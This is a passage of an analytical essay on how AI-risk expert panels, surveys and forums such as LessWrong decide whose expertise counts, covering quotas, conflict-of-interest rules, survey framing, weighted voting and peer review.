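The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets much more precise rules on nationality. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets at least one member and at most three, provided that someone suitable applies and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. These 30 countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one of the underrepresented gender.

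Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament and took part in negotiations on the AI Act, criticised the quotas before the Commission chose anyone. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025), he doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus each have an expert on the most advanced AI. He wanted specialists with a record of examining companies' claims, including people outside the companies who test models and people in their twenties and thirties. He thought earlier European expert groups had too many generalists.

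All 27 EU countries have a member on the panel, and seven have three. Eleven members come from outside the 30 countries, one short of the maximum, so the quota may well have kept out some strong candidates from elsewhere. But it did not keep out the people Zenner had in mind. Yoshua Bengio is a member, and so is Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Nobody can say how much expertise the panel lost because of the quotas without comparing its members with the applicants the Commission rejected.

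Members must also be independent of companies that provide AI systems. The call excludes anyone who works for such a company or has a contract with one. The regulation is slightly looser, because it excludes them only if the relationship could affect their independence. The difference matters to someone a company pays to look for flaws in its models. Zenner points out that many of the best people have contracts or research grants of this kind, and thinks a panel can include them if enough other members have no such ties.

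Past employment does not disqualify applicants, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, is a member. Applicants have to declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, including grants from non-profit organisations, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Someone with a financial stake in the danger being dismissed may therefore have to stay off the panel, while someone whose funding depends on the danger being real only has to declare that funding. This difference in treatment is defensible for a body that helps to supervise companies, since an employee would be judging their own employer.

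If at least three panel members ask, the chair may request a hearing with outside stakeholders, and the Commission must publish its conclusions. The forum post's unknown author could be heard this way without qualifying as an expert, but would first have to interest three panel members.

The United Nations chose the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI from over 2,600 applicants. It looked for "outstanding expertise", a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. These criteria don't require a doctorate, but they also set no threshold that applicants can check themselves against, so a rejected applicant cannot tell whether they lacked expertise or came from a country with too many good candidates.

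### Who counted as an expert in the Delphi study

The organisers of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, wrote a more specific rule that did not mention degrees. People could qualify in either of two ways:

- at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation, a government AI agency or a think tank, or a university post focused on AI governance or risk
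- at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk

Of the 272 people, 269 met the condition on experience, 231 met the condition on research and 228 met both. So 41, or 15 per cent, qualified on experience alone, and three on research alone.

The 41 may have had no publications, but they had held relevant posts, which are also credentials. The second condition was meant for people who had done the research without having had the job, but it let in hardly anyone. Perhaps few such people exist, or few of them heard about the study. The organisers invited 826 people from a database of conference attendees and authors and through participants' recommendations, and 163 of these completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or a public form on which anyone could nominate themselves.

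A substantive contribution could be a peer-reviewed publication, a policy document or a well-circulated preprint "with evidence of community uptake". Uptake seems to mean that other people had read or used the work, not that its author had answered criticism. The rule does not mention forum posts, so it is unclear whether three widely discussed posts would have been enough, though someone who had turned them into arXiv papers would probably have qualified. The organisers applied the rule through screening questions at the start of the survey, so applicants were presumably the first to judge their own work.

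About a fifth of the paper's 188 authors, most of whom took part as experts, describe themselves as independent instead of naming an institution. Some may have doctorates, but the study was evidently open to people without a current post.

The study was also open to people the EU panel would exclude, and nine participants worked at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which employs two of the authors, paid for the study and reviewed its design. The organisers say that the bank did not influence the results and that collecting answers anonymously limited the effect of individual interests. Nine people could not have changed the overall results much, but because the answers were anonymous, readers cannot check whether those nine answered differently from the rest.

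### Why the rounds were anonymous

The Delphi method collects opinions from a group of people in several rounds without having them meet. In September 2025, participants gave ratings and could add their reasons. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the reasons but not the names, and could change their answers. They did the same in November.

Suppose nine people estimate the chance of some disaster. Eight of them say 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 per cent, and a famous professor says 40. The median is 5. If they meet in person and each of the eight moves their estimate halfway towards the professor's, the median rises to 22.5, even if the professor gave no reasons. In an anonymous round, the others see the estimate of 40 and the reasons for it, but not who gave them. They will change their estimates if the reasons are good, and equally good reasons from someone without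 a degree have the same chance of persuading them.

Anonymity hides whose judgment deserves extra weight, though this matters less when everyone involved knows the subject. It also doesn't reduce the pressure to agree with the majority, since the charts show each participant where most of the others stand. Agreement in the last round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first round would have been.

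The organisers also used language models to summarise the comments. In a sample screen about AI systems with goals of their own, the summary appears above a list of 12 comments. Participants could read them all, but anyone in a hurry would have seen only the arguments the model selected.

People rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge of it, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. The organisers warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity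 among those who rated it, but eighth when all 272 people named their top three concerns. The rank may have changed because more people answered or because the question was different.

The EU's panel and the Delphi study also share at least four people, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. Agreement between the two about a risk is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

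### Surveys of people who publish on machine learning

A survey can avoid judging individuals by inviting everyone who has published at certain conferences or in certain journals. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the long-term effects of AI, has used this rule since 2016. It ran the survey again in 2024, but the fullest published results are from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports those results, which come from people who had recently published at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

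The group wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 responded, a rate of 15 per cent according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent for two questions and 10 per cent for the third.

Anyone can check who qualifies under this rule, and the organisers cannot favour people who agree with them. But it would exclude the forum post's author, along with Thorstad and most other philosophers who have written about the danger. It would also admit people who have never studied the danger, and Field's survey suggests there are many of them. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

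People often suspect that those who worry about extinction were more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. It also looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and their median was also 5 per cent.

This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the result, but it also supports the complaint that many respondents are not experts on the question. If people who can hardly remember thinking about a subject give the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent may partly be what people say when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. The survey is strong evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that the chance is about 5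 per cent.

The same survey could support very different headlines. Grace and colleagues found that 55 per cent of respondents said people's concerns about future risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, but 70 per cent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does.

### AI researchers and the public

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects to asking researchers for a probability of extinction at all. It says that doing so treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, and reveals little of their uncertainty and differences of opinion. The second criticism is unfair, because the published answers vary very widely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing of the extinction question.

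O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They drew their sample from people who had written AI papers on arXiv, including some who apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects. They invited 99,516 people in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed amount to 4.3 per cent of the invitations. The people who answered could therefore differ more from those who did not than in the AI Impacts survey.

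Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by other misuse and misinformation. The figure for existential risk is low partly because the researchers counted worries about alignment and control (4 per cent) and about humans losing their agency (1 per cent) separately. Together, the three categories make up about 8 per cent, or less if some answers fell into more than one.

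The 3 per cent is the share of people who worry about extinction most, while the AI Impacts median of 5 per cent is how likely a typical respondent thinks extinction is, so the two figures are compatible. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which they may think is certain. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

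O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers with members of the British public who had answered a government survey in 2023.

| Answer | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh the risks, or the two balance | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The two groups disagreed much more about the benefits than about the harms. Both most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime from a list of possible harms. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, although those in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest. It still suggests that replacing a panel of AI researchers with members of the public would change the panel's view of AI's benefits more than its list of present harms.

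### How much the choice of group matters

Recruiting experts at a conference also selects for the outlook that brought them there. The best way to see how membership affects the results is to ask different groups the same question at the same time. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in 2012 and 2013 that used one questionnaire for several groups, including the 100 most cited AI researchers, people at conferences on human-level AI, and people at a philosophy conference who were often critical of claims that progress would be easy.

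The 2022 forecasting tournament is a more recent example. Besides superforecasters and AI experts, it included specialists in other dangers. Grace and colleagues report the groups' median probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with the range of uncertainty around each median:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
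| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

Defining experts as specialists in existential risk gives a figure about 12 times as high as relying on superforecasters. But the sample included only 15 general existential risk experts, and the intervals for the three groups of specialists overlap so much that the differences between them may be due to chance. Including or excluding superforecasters makes a clearer difference than choosing among the specialists.

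Comparisons between separate studies are much harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of power was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI Impacts' respondents. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. But the organisers also added a qualification to the question, offered ranges instead of letting people write any number, and asked more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal.

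Wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two should arrive at around the same time, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Respondents received their questions at random, so the 69-year gap cannot come from a difference in expertise.

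### What a convener should publish

A person with good arguments and no degree would meet a different obstacle under each of these rules.

| Body or survey | What would get the forum post's author in | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| EU panel | "Equivalent experience" and proven scientific impact | Nobody has defined equivalence |
| UN panel | "Outstanding expertise" | No threshold to check against |
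| Delphi study | Two years in a relevant role, or three substantive works | Forum posts may not count |
| AI Impacts survey | One recent paper at a listed venue | Work published elsewhere does not count |
| O'Donovan and colleagues' survey | One AI paper on arXiv, and luck in the random draw | arXiv's own entry rules |

Conveners should publish their criteria before inviting anyone, and link each criterion to a question the panel has to answer. For example, a panel on safety tests needs people who have designed or defeated such tests. The criteria should also state any quotas, as the EU's do, so that applicants know how many seats are open to them. Whether to reserve seats for people affected by AI is a separate question about representation.

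An alternative to a degree requirement is useful only if applicants can tell whether they meet it. A convener might accept three years of testing AI systems, or three pieces of work, published anywhere, that two outside specialists judge to be as good as peer-reviewed papers. The convener should report how many people applied and how many got in by each route. If 200 people without a doctorate apply and none gets in, the convener should be able to say whether none of them met the alternative requirement or it was not applied in practice.

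Conveners should justify each exclusion, because it removes knowledge as well as bias. Barring AI company employees from a panel that supervises those companies reduces conflicts of interest, but it also excludes people who have seen unreleased systems. The panel can recover some of their knowledge by questioning them as non-voting witnesses. Conveners should publish members' interests, including both shares in AI companies and grants from organisations that campaign about AI risk.

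Publishing members' interests and CVs rules out anyone who needs to stay pseudonymous. A convener could verify such a person's identity and interests privately and accept written evidence from them, or include them in an anonymous Delphi round. Giving them a vote on a public panel is harder to justify, because outsiders could not check their interests.

The most important thing to publish with a survey figure is a description of the respondents, placed right next to it. "AI experts see a 5 per cent chance of extinction" leaves out who was counted as an expert. It is more accurate to say that 5 per cent was the median answer among 1,321 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, many of whom had given the subject little thought.

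## Checking whether authority is shared equally

A panel can publish all its criteria and still exclude people whose knowledge it needs. Miller and Pinto expect this to happen under any rule meant to define exactly who has relevant expertise. They accept Longino's tempered norm, under which ability and training may decide who takes part but wealth and rank may not. But they doubt that anyone can turn it into a fair admission rule.

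### Why a rule about expertise goes wrong

Identifying experts takes expertise. This does little harm in an established subject, because most people agree on who should judge. In a new subject, people from several fields claim to be the experts, and nobody can choose between them without already knowing the subject. The organisers of the Delphi study, for example, had to decide which jobs and publications made someone an expert on AI risk before they could consult any experts.

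Expertise is also a social status. Recognised experts get to decide what the problem is, what would count as solving it and, when their solution fails, what went wrong. Miller and Pinto infer that if some people already have more standing than they deserve, a rule that rewards recognised expertise will give them still more.

One example is the Cumbrian sheep farmers studied by the sociologist Brian Wynne. Radiation specialists dismissed what the farmers told them about the local soil and where their sheep grazed, so they predicted how contamination from Chernobyl would decline without using that information. Entomologists similarly dismissed what beekeepers told them about pesticides.

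Miller and Pinto attribute such mistakes partly to scientists' higher status. Scientists also try hard to avoid false positives, so they set a standard of proof that farmers can rarely meet, and they distrust knowledge they cannot standardise. Farmers and beekeepers have long run trials. These trials have looser controls than laboratory experiments, but Miller and Pinto think the results can be a more reliable guide to what works locally.

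The fear of false positives matters for AI risk because missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers should examine every claim that a system is safe as though it were false. This would help critics without credentials, because finding one failure is much easier than proving there are none.

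Even a rule that perfectly identified people with the right knowledge could not make them use it honestly. Miller and Pinto cite a survey in which 15.5 per cent of scientists admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder. AI companies can also pressure their researchers. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

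Miller and Pinto also find a conflict within Longino's norm. It requires a community to ignore people's social background when deciding whom to take seriously, but to treat the absence of women and minorities as a flaw. They think a better definition of expertise can't resolve this. The conflict is milder if the two demands apply at different stages. A moderator can ignore who wrote a post when judging it, and check once a year which groups rarely get posts accepted.

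### Seats for three groups

Instead of defining expertise, Miller and Pinto would make sure that three groups take part as equals:

- credentialed experts, with little or no preference for the most prestigious
- people who seem to have relevant expertise from experience
- people with a stake in the outcome, especially those whom the discussion usually leaves out

The second group includes nurses and midwives, farmers and fishermen, skilled amateurs and citizen scientists. They should do more than supply information for credentialed experts to approve. Miller and Pinto say that when it is unclear whether the expertise of someone from an underrepresented group is relevant, a community should err on the side of including that person.

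Workers who label and rate data for AI companies have experience that bears on the forum post's claim about what companies reward in training. They know what earns a high rating and whether they have time to check an answer before rating it. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), an interview with several critics of the AI industry, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed describes these workers as badly paid and among those doing the hardest jobs in AI. They may be the closest equivalent in this debate to Wynne's farmers.

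The third group, people with a stake in the outcome, is harder to single out. If AI might kill everyone, everyone has a stake, so having one is no reason to include one person in the debate over another. Having a stake is a more useful test for narrower harms, such as job losses or surveillance, which affect some people more than others.

Miller and Pinto want stakeholders included to improve knowledge as well as fairness. If tobacco companies paid for many kinds of study, and all of them found that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, the evidence would look varied and strong. Someone outside the group of funded researchers would be more likely to notice the problem. Critics object that a uniform group could learn to use a wider range of methods. Miller and Pinto reply that such groups are often unaware of what they don't know.

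They do set limits, repeating a warning by the historian Naomi Oreskes against mistaking celebrities, lobbyists and newspaper columnists for uncredentialed experts. They are also wary of people whom wealthy organisations pay to pose as ordinary stakeholders, such as patients' groups that are fronts for drug companies. In the AI debate, the same suspicion should apply to a users' association funded by an AI company and to a citizens' campaign funded by donors already convinced of the danger. Nobody can apply this limit unless such groups disclose who funds them.

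### Erring towards inclusion in a flood

A forum that errs towards inclusion has to publish more bad posts, and language models greatly increase the number. The invented forum described earlier receives 5,000 first posts, of which 20 are good. With its original cut-off, it publishes 16 good posts and 249 bad ones. If the moderators lower the cut-off until 19 good posts get through, the same two bell curves imply that 20 per cent of the bad ones, or 996, will also get through. The forum then publishes 249 extra bad posts for each extra good author it admits, compared with 49 before language models increased the number of bad posts.

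Only about 2 per cent of the forum's posts would then be good, and many readers would stop opening posts by newcomers. The three extra authors could now speak, but they and the other 16 would lose much of their audience.

Moderators could instead give a second reading to the 750 posts between the two cut-offs. At five minutes each, this would take about 62 hours, or 21 hours for each good author found, even if the second reader never made a mistake. They could save most of that time by prioritizing authors who describe relevant experience, such as two years of rating chatbot answers. This is closer to Miller and Pinto's advice, which concerns people who seem to have some expertise, not everyone who submits a text. But anyone can invent a job, so moderators would sometimes have to ask for evidence.

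Erring towards inclusion does less harm on a panel. One badly chosen member among the EU panel's 60 can waste some of the others' time but is very unlikely to change the result of a majority vote. Including one person whose knowledge changes a decision may make up for several such mistakes.

### Whether a community must answer everybody

Longino's norm requires scientists to answer critics, but her other norms limit this duty, since critics must appeal to public standards and a community need not keep repeating an answer. These limits address the common objection that the norm would make scientists spend all their time answering cranks.

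Miller and Pinto think the fear is exaggerated. Some respected philosophers defend versions of intelligent design and others take them seriously, yet philosophy has not collapsed. They also argue that hostility to science often results from exclusion. The AIDS activists stopped rejecting clinical methods outright once they had a part in designing trials. Miller and Pinto therefore think scientists should make the first friendly move, though they need not admit people who keep rejecting science whatever anyone says. This advice is sensible for dealing with a few organised critics, but it helps less with thousands of unconnected strangers, because a forum's moderators cannot get to know them all.

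A harder problem, raised by the philosopher Hicks, is that if a community needs every relevant perspective, Longino's account seems to require it to cultivate racist and sexist scientists. The most common reply is that such people fail to take up criticism. Hicks thinks this misses what is wrong with them. A racist who patiently answered every critic would pass that test. In Hicks's view, holding odious moral views is enough to justify marginalizing someone.

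That answer is convincing about Nazis, but it would be a risky general rule for the AI debate, where people disagree about whose views are odious. Émile Torres, a former AI safety researcher who now criticises the field, told Hendrix that the ideology behind it is ultimately about marginalising or even eliminating the human species. People who work on AI safety because they don't want everyone to die would presumably reject this description. Under such a rule, each side could exclude the other on moral grounds without answering its arguments.

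Another objection, which Goldman pressed, is that insiders decide who is qualified. Miller and Pinto's scheme only reduces this problem, because somebody must still judge who "seemingly" has relevant experience. But a vague test that gives outsiders the benefit of the doubt is harder to abuse than a precise one that doesn't.

Miller and Pinto, drawing on the philosopher Menachem Fisch, argue that insiders also need outsiders because people cannot fully criticise the standards on which their own criticism rests. An outsider with different standards can make insiders doubt their own, but only if they see the outsider as offering a real alternative. A sociologist's critique won't have this effect if the forum that publishes it treats it as a curiosity.

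Any standard will still exclude someone. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, describes how Robert Boyle and other seventeenth-century scientists made public experiments the way to settle questions about nature. People who rejected experiments lost their authority, whether or not Boyle's arguments had convinced them. Sample argues that Longino's account also depends on a form of political liberalism, and that philosophers who recommend such standards should defend the politics behind them too. LessWrong's preference for numerical probabilities similarly reduces the authority of people who reason carefully in other ways.

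### How much a vote weighs on LessWrong

Getting past the moderators is little use to the forum post's author if hardly anyone then sees the post. LessWrong ranks recent posts by a mixture of age and score, and some users' votes change the score more than others'. A user can cast an ordinary vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. A page by jimrandomh and others lists what each is worth:

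| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A new user's vote is worth one point, so it takes nine new users to cancel a strong vote by someone with 10,000 karma, and 16 to cancel the strongest possible vote.

Suppose 20 newcomers vote for a critical post and ten regulars with 10,000 karma vote against it. An ordinary vote counts as 1 from a newcomer and 2 from a regular, so if everyone casts an ordinary vote, the total is 0. If three of the regulars cast strong votes, which count as 9 each, the total is 20 − 27 − 14, or −21, although two-thirds of the voters voted for the post.

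Unequal votes make sense if regulars are better judges. If newcomers are right about whether a post is good 60 per cent of the time, each newcomer's upvote multiplies the odds that the post is good by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Two independent upvotes multiply the odds by 2.25, so a regular's vote should count as much as two newcomers' votes if the regular is right 69 per cent of the time. That difference is believable, so the two-to-one ratio for ordinary votes is easy to defend. For a regular's vote to count as much as nine newcomers' votes, the regular would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time, because nine independent upvotes multiply the odds by 1.5⁹, or about 38.

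Regulars may save strong votes for the posts they are most confident about, which would justify giving those votes some extra weight. But the votes of regulars who learned from the same essays are not independent, so adding them up overstates the evidence.

A user in *Vote strength*, a LessWrong discussion, recalls that weighted voting was partly meant to stop waves of new users from swamping the site's culture. The Effective Altruism Forum runs on the same software. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one of its users was shocked that insiders could have 16 times an outsider's voting power and thought this would encourage groupthink. Another replied that LessWrong is meant to be a walled garden with walls low enough to climb. The figure of 16 was too high for the Effective Altruism Forum at the time. Nobody there had 25,000 karma, so the strongest vote was worth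 nine by LessWrong's table.

Users also disagreed in *Vote power should scale with karma*. One wanted to keep the weighting but shrink it, because a couple of heavy downvotes could quickly bury a reasonable comment. Another said weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable, and usually agreed with the result when a post's score fell below zero.

The barriers are low at first, since a user needs only 100 karma for a strong vote worth three points. But most karma comes from people whose votes already count for more, so the quickest way to gain influence is to write what they like. Users with over 2,000 karma can also moderate the comments on their own front-page posts, and the site automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post. A critic whom regulars dislike may therefore lose both readers and the chance to reply.

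LessWrong bans mass downvoting and voting from second accounts. It also has a separate agreement vote on comments, so readers can mark a comment as wrong but worth reading. The agreement vote helps only if readers use it differently from the regular vote.

### The culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe

Influence in AI safety also depends on money, jobs and friends. To study how the field formed and keeps itself going, Ahmed and colleagues examined four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions (Science & Justice Research Center, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself*, 2025). They found that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its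 activities reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, get career advice from the same network, find a job at an AI company, and keep reading the community's forums for research ideas. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their views reach people who have never visited the forums.

Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to these causes. Some computer science professors accepted grants that freed them from teaching, and didn't look into the ideas behind the money. She also said that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. She gave no figures for how common this was, but hiding such connections would make it harder for outsiders to see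 the interests involved.

Reporting by Transformer supports the view that the community is close. One funder, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Choosing acquaintances saves time, but it favours people who can afford to live near San Francisco or London and meet people already in the field. Under Longino's norm, money should have limited influence whether it comes from a charitable funder or an AI company.

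Ahmed and colleagues explain how beliefs spread, but true beliefs could spread in the same way. Many academic fields also have shared assumptions, a few dominant funders and members who marry each other. To show that AI safety shares authority less equally than most fields, someone would have to compare it with others, for instance by counting how often researchers in each respond to outside criticism.

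The critics also have their own circle. Ahmed and colleagues published in a special issue edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who wanted a home for papers about power in AI. Burrell said the contributors reviewed one another's work, because earlier reviewers, including some in interdisciplinary computing, had discouraged several of them from discussing power explicitly or criticising the community. If so, computer science may be as hard for a sociologist to enter as LessWrong is for a machine learning researcher.

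People can also be included in the debate and still find that their kind of evidence is dismissed. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, activists and others, reports that AI ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and numbers, but not when it was based on people's lived experience. A data worker on a panel could have their experience dismissed in the same way.

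### Peer review or open comments

Thorstad thinks AI safety would be more credible if more of its work went through peer review. A journal sends a paper to at least two specialists, who do not know each other's names and often do not know the author's. They can insist on changes or recommend rejection. People who comment on a forum post are volunteers who may know little about the subject. They usually write after publication, in front of a community whose goodwill they may need, and the author can ignore them.

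His evidence is that reviewers' opinions predict later success. Medical research projects with better scores from the US National Institutes of Health led to more publications and citations, and papers that referees at four top economics journals rated more highly were later cited more. This shows that reviewers can tell what other researchers will use, but it is weaker evidence that they can tell what is true. Both examples also come from fields with established specialists, whereas an editor who receives a paper on AI takeover must first decide who the specialists are.

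Researchers who prefer forums answer that comments are faster and more public. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months. A neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong argued that journals keep experts' discussion of a paper private, while a forum lets everyone read and join it. Another researcher put the same paper through both processes, and the objection that proved strongest, about how fast a trend was accelerating, came up only on LessWrong and Twitter.

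Others in AI safety agree with Thorstad. One doctoral student pointed out that when an author and a commenter are still arguing six replies down, almost nobody reads the exchange and the post stands. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write academic papers, and were too busy. Krueger wondered whether staying out of journals also protected them from more skilled competitors. Others disagreed, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post. But when one forum user showed some posts to machine learning researchers, they could not tell what the posts meant, or assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author.

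Neither system guarantees that anybody checks the results. Navaie reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 per cent. The test is also harsh, because other people usually replicate a paper only after it appears, too late for the paper to cite them.

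Peer review treats unknown authors more fairly when it hides their names. The forum post's author would then compete on the same terms as Hinton, which is impossible on a site that displays names and karma. But nearly all reviewers have doctorates and publications, so fewer people can judge the work. Open comments let anyone criticise, and everyone can see which criticisms the author has ignored. A researcher could use both by submitting a paper anonymously and then answering comments on a public copy.

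### Four questions for every standard

Miller and Pinto call a rule discriminatory if its requirements have no rational connection to what it grants. The connection need not be perfect. A minimum voting age excludes some mature teenagers, but nobody can examine every citizen's judgment. A degree requirement is a similar shortcut, although everyone reaches voting age without effort, while a doctorate takes years. Some reliable shortcuts are still wrong because they demean people who already have low status. A forum that turned away everyone from a poor country because it had received many bad posts from there would wrong the people there who write good posts, even if its statistics were correct.

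A fair standard should exclude people only for reasons that bear on what they could contribute, and outsiders should be able to learn what it requires and meet it with reasonable effort and expense. Once people are admitted, sharing authority also requires that critics get answers and that people who are often wrong lose standing.

| Standard | Does the ground for exclusion bear on ability? | Can outsiders learn and meet it at reasonable cost? | Do critics get answers? | Can people lose standing through error? |
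|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees | Partly: the training covers some questions about AI risk and not others | No: the requirement is clear, but takes years | No: a degree obliges nobody to reply | Hardly: mistakes do not cancel a doctorate |
| Open argument | Yes, if readers judge only the reasoning | Mostly: writing is cheap, but authors must know what others have already said | Often, though authors can ignore comments | Yes for the argument, less so for a famous author |
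| Demonstrated skill | Yes for existing systems, no for much more capable ones | Partly: open models are cheap to study, private ones are closed | Sometimes: a failed replication is hard to dismiss | Partly: bad work hurts, but a fellowship stays on a CV |
| Track record | Yes for similar questions, doubtful for extinction | Mostly: forecasting is cheap but takes years to score | Partly: outcomes expose errors, but forecasters need not explain themselves | Yes, if someone keeps score and the name stays the same |
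| Forum reputation | Partly: votes reward quality and agreement together | Partly: the rules are public, but newcomers must learn the regulars' tastes | Often, and quickly, but unpopular critics may sink from view | Hardly: karma from old posts remains |

Forum reputation is hard to lose because karma is a running total. A user with 12,000 karma could write 40 posts that each scored −50 and still have 10,000, enough for a strong vote worth nine points. Popular posts from 2015 still count toward their author's voting power even if events have since proved them wrong, unless people go back and vote them down.

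Under every standard, access to the debate is more equal than influence within it. A doctorate from an obscure university meets the EU panel's requirement as well as one from a famous university. But once people have the title, interviewers ask them questions their training never covered. Open argument admits anyone who can write a clear post, but which posts get read depends largely on votes and well-known names. The Delphi study's anonymous rounds avoided much of this.

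Self-taught researchers can prove their skill on open models, but they have far less influence over the most capable systems because companies decide who may test those. People can also remain influential without a track record. A pseudonymous forecaster may publish hundreds of scored predictions while newspapers quote a celebrated scientist who has never had one scored. titotal did get the AI 2027 model changed, but only after finding errors that other people could check. The gap is widest in forum reputation, since a newcomer who gets past the moderators still has a ninth of the voting power of a regular with 10,000 karma.

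A forum could check whether newcomers' criticisms get fewer substantive replies than equally good ones from users with high karma. It could collect 25 serious criticisms from each group, using someone who cannot see the names to match them in pairs of similar quality. It could then count how many got a substantive reply. If 20 of the 25 from high-karma users did and only 10 of the 25 from newcomers did, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.
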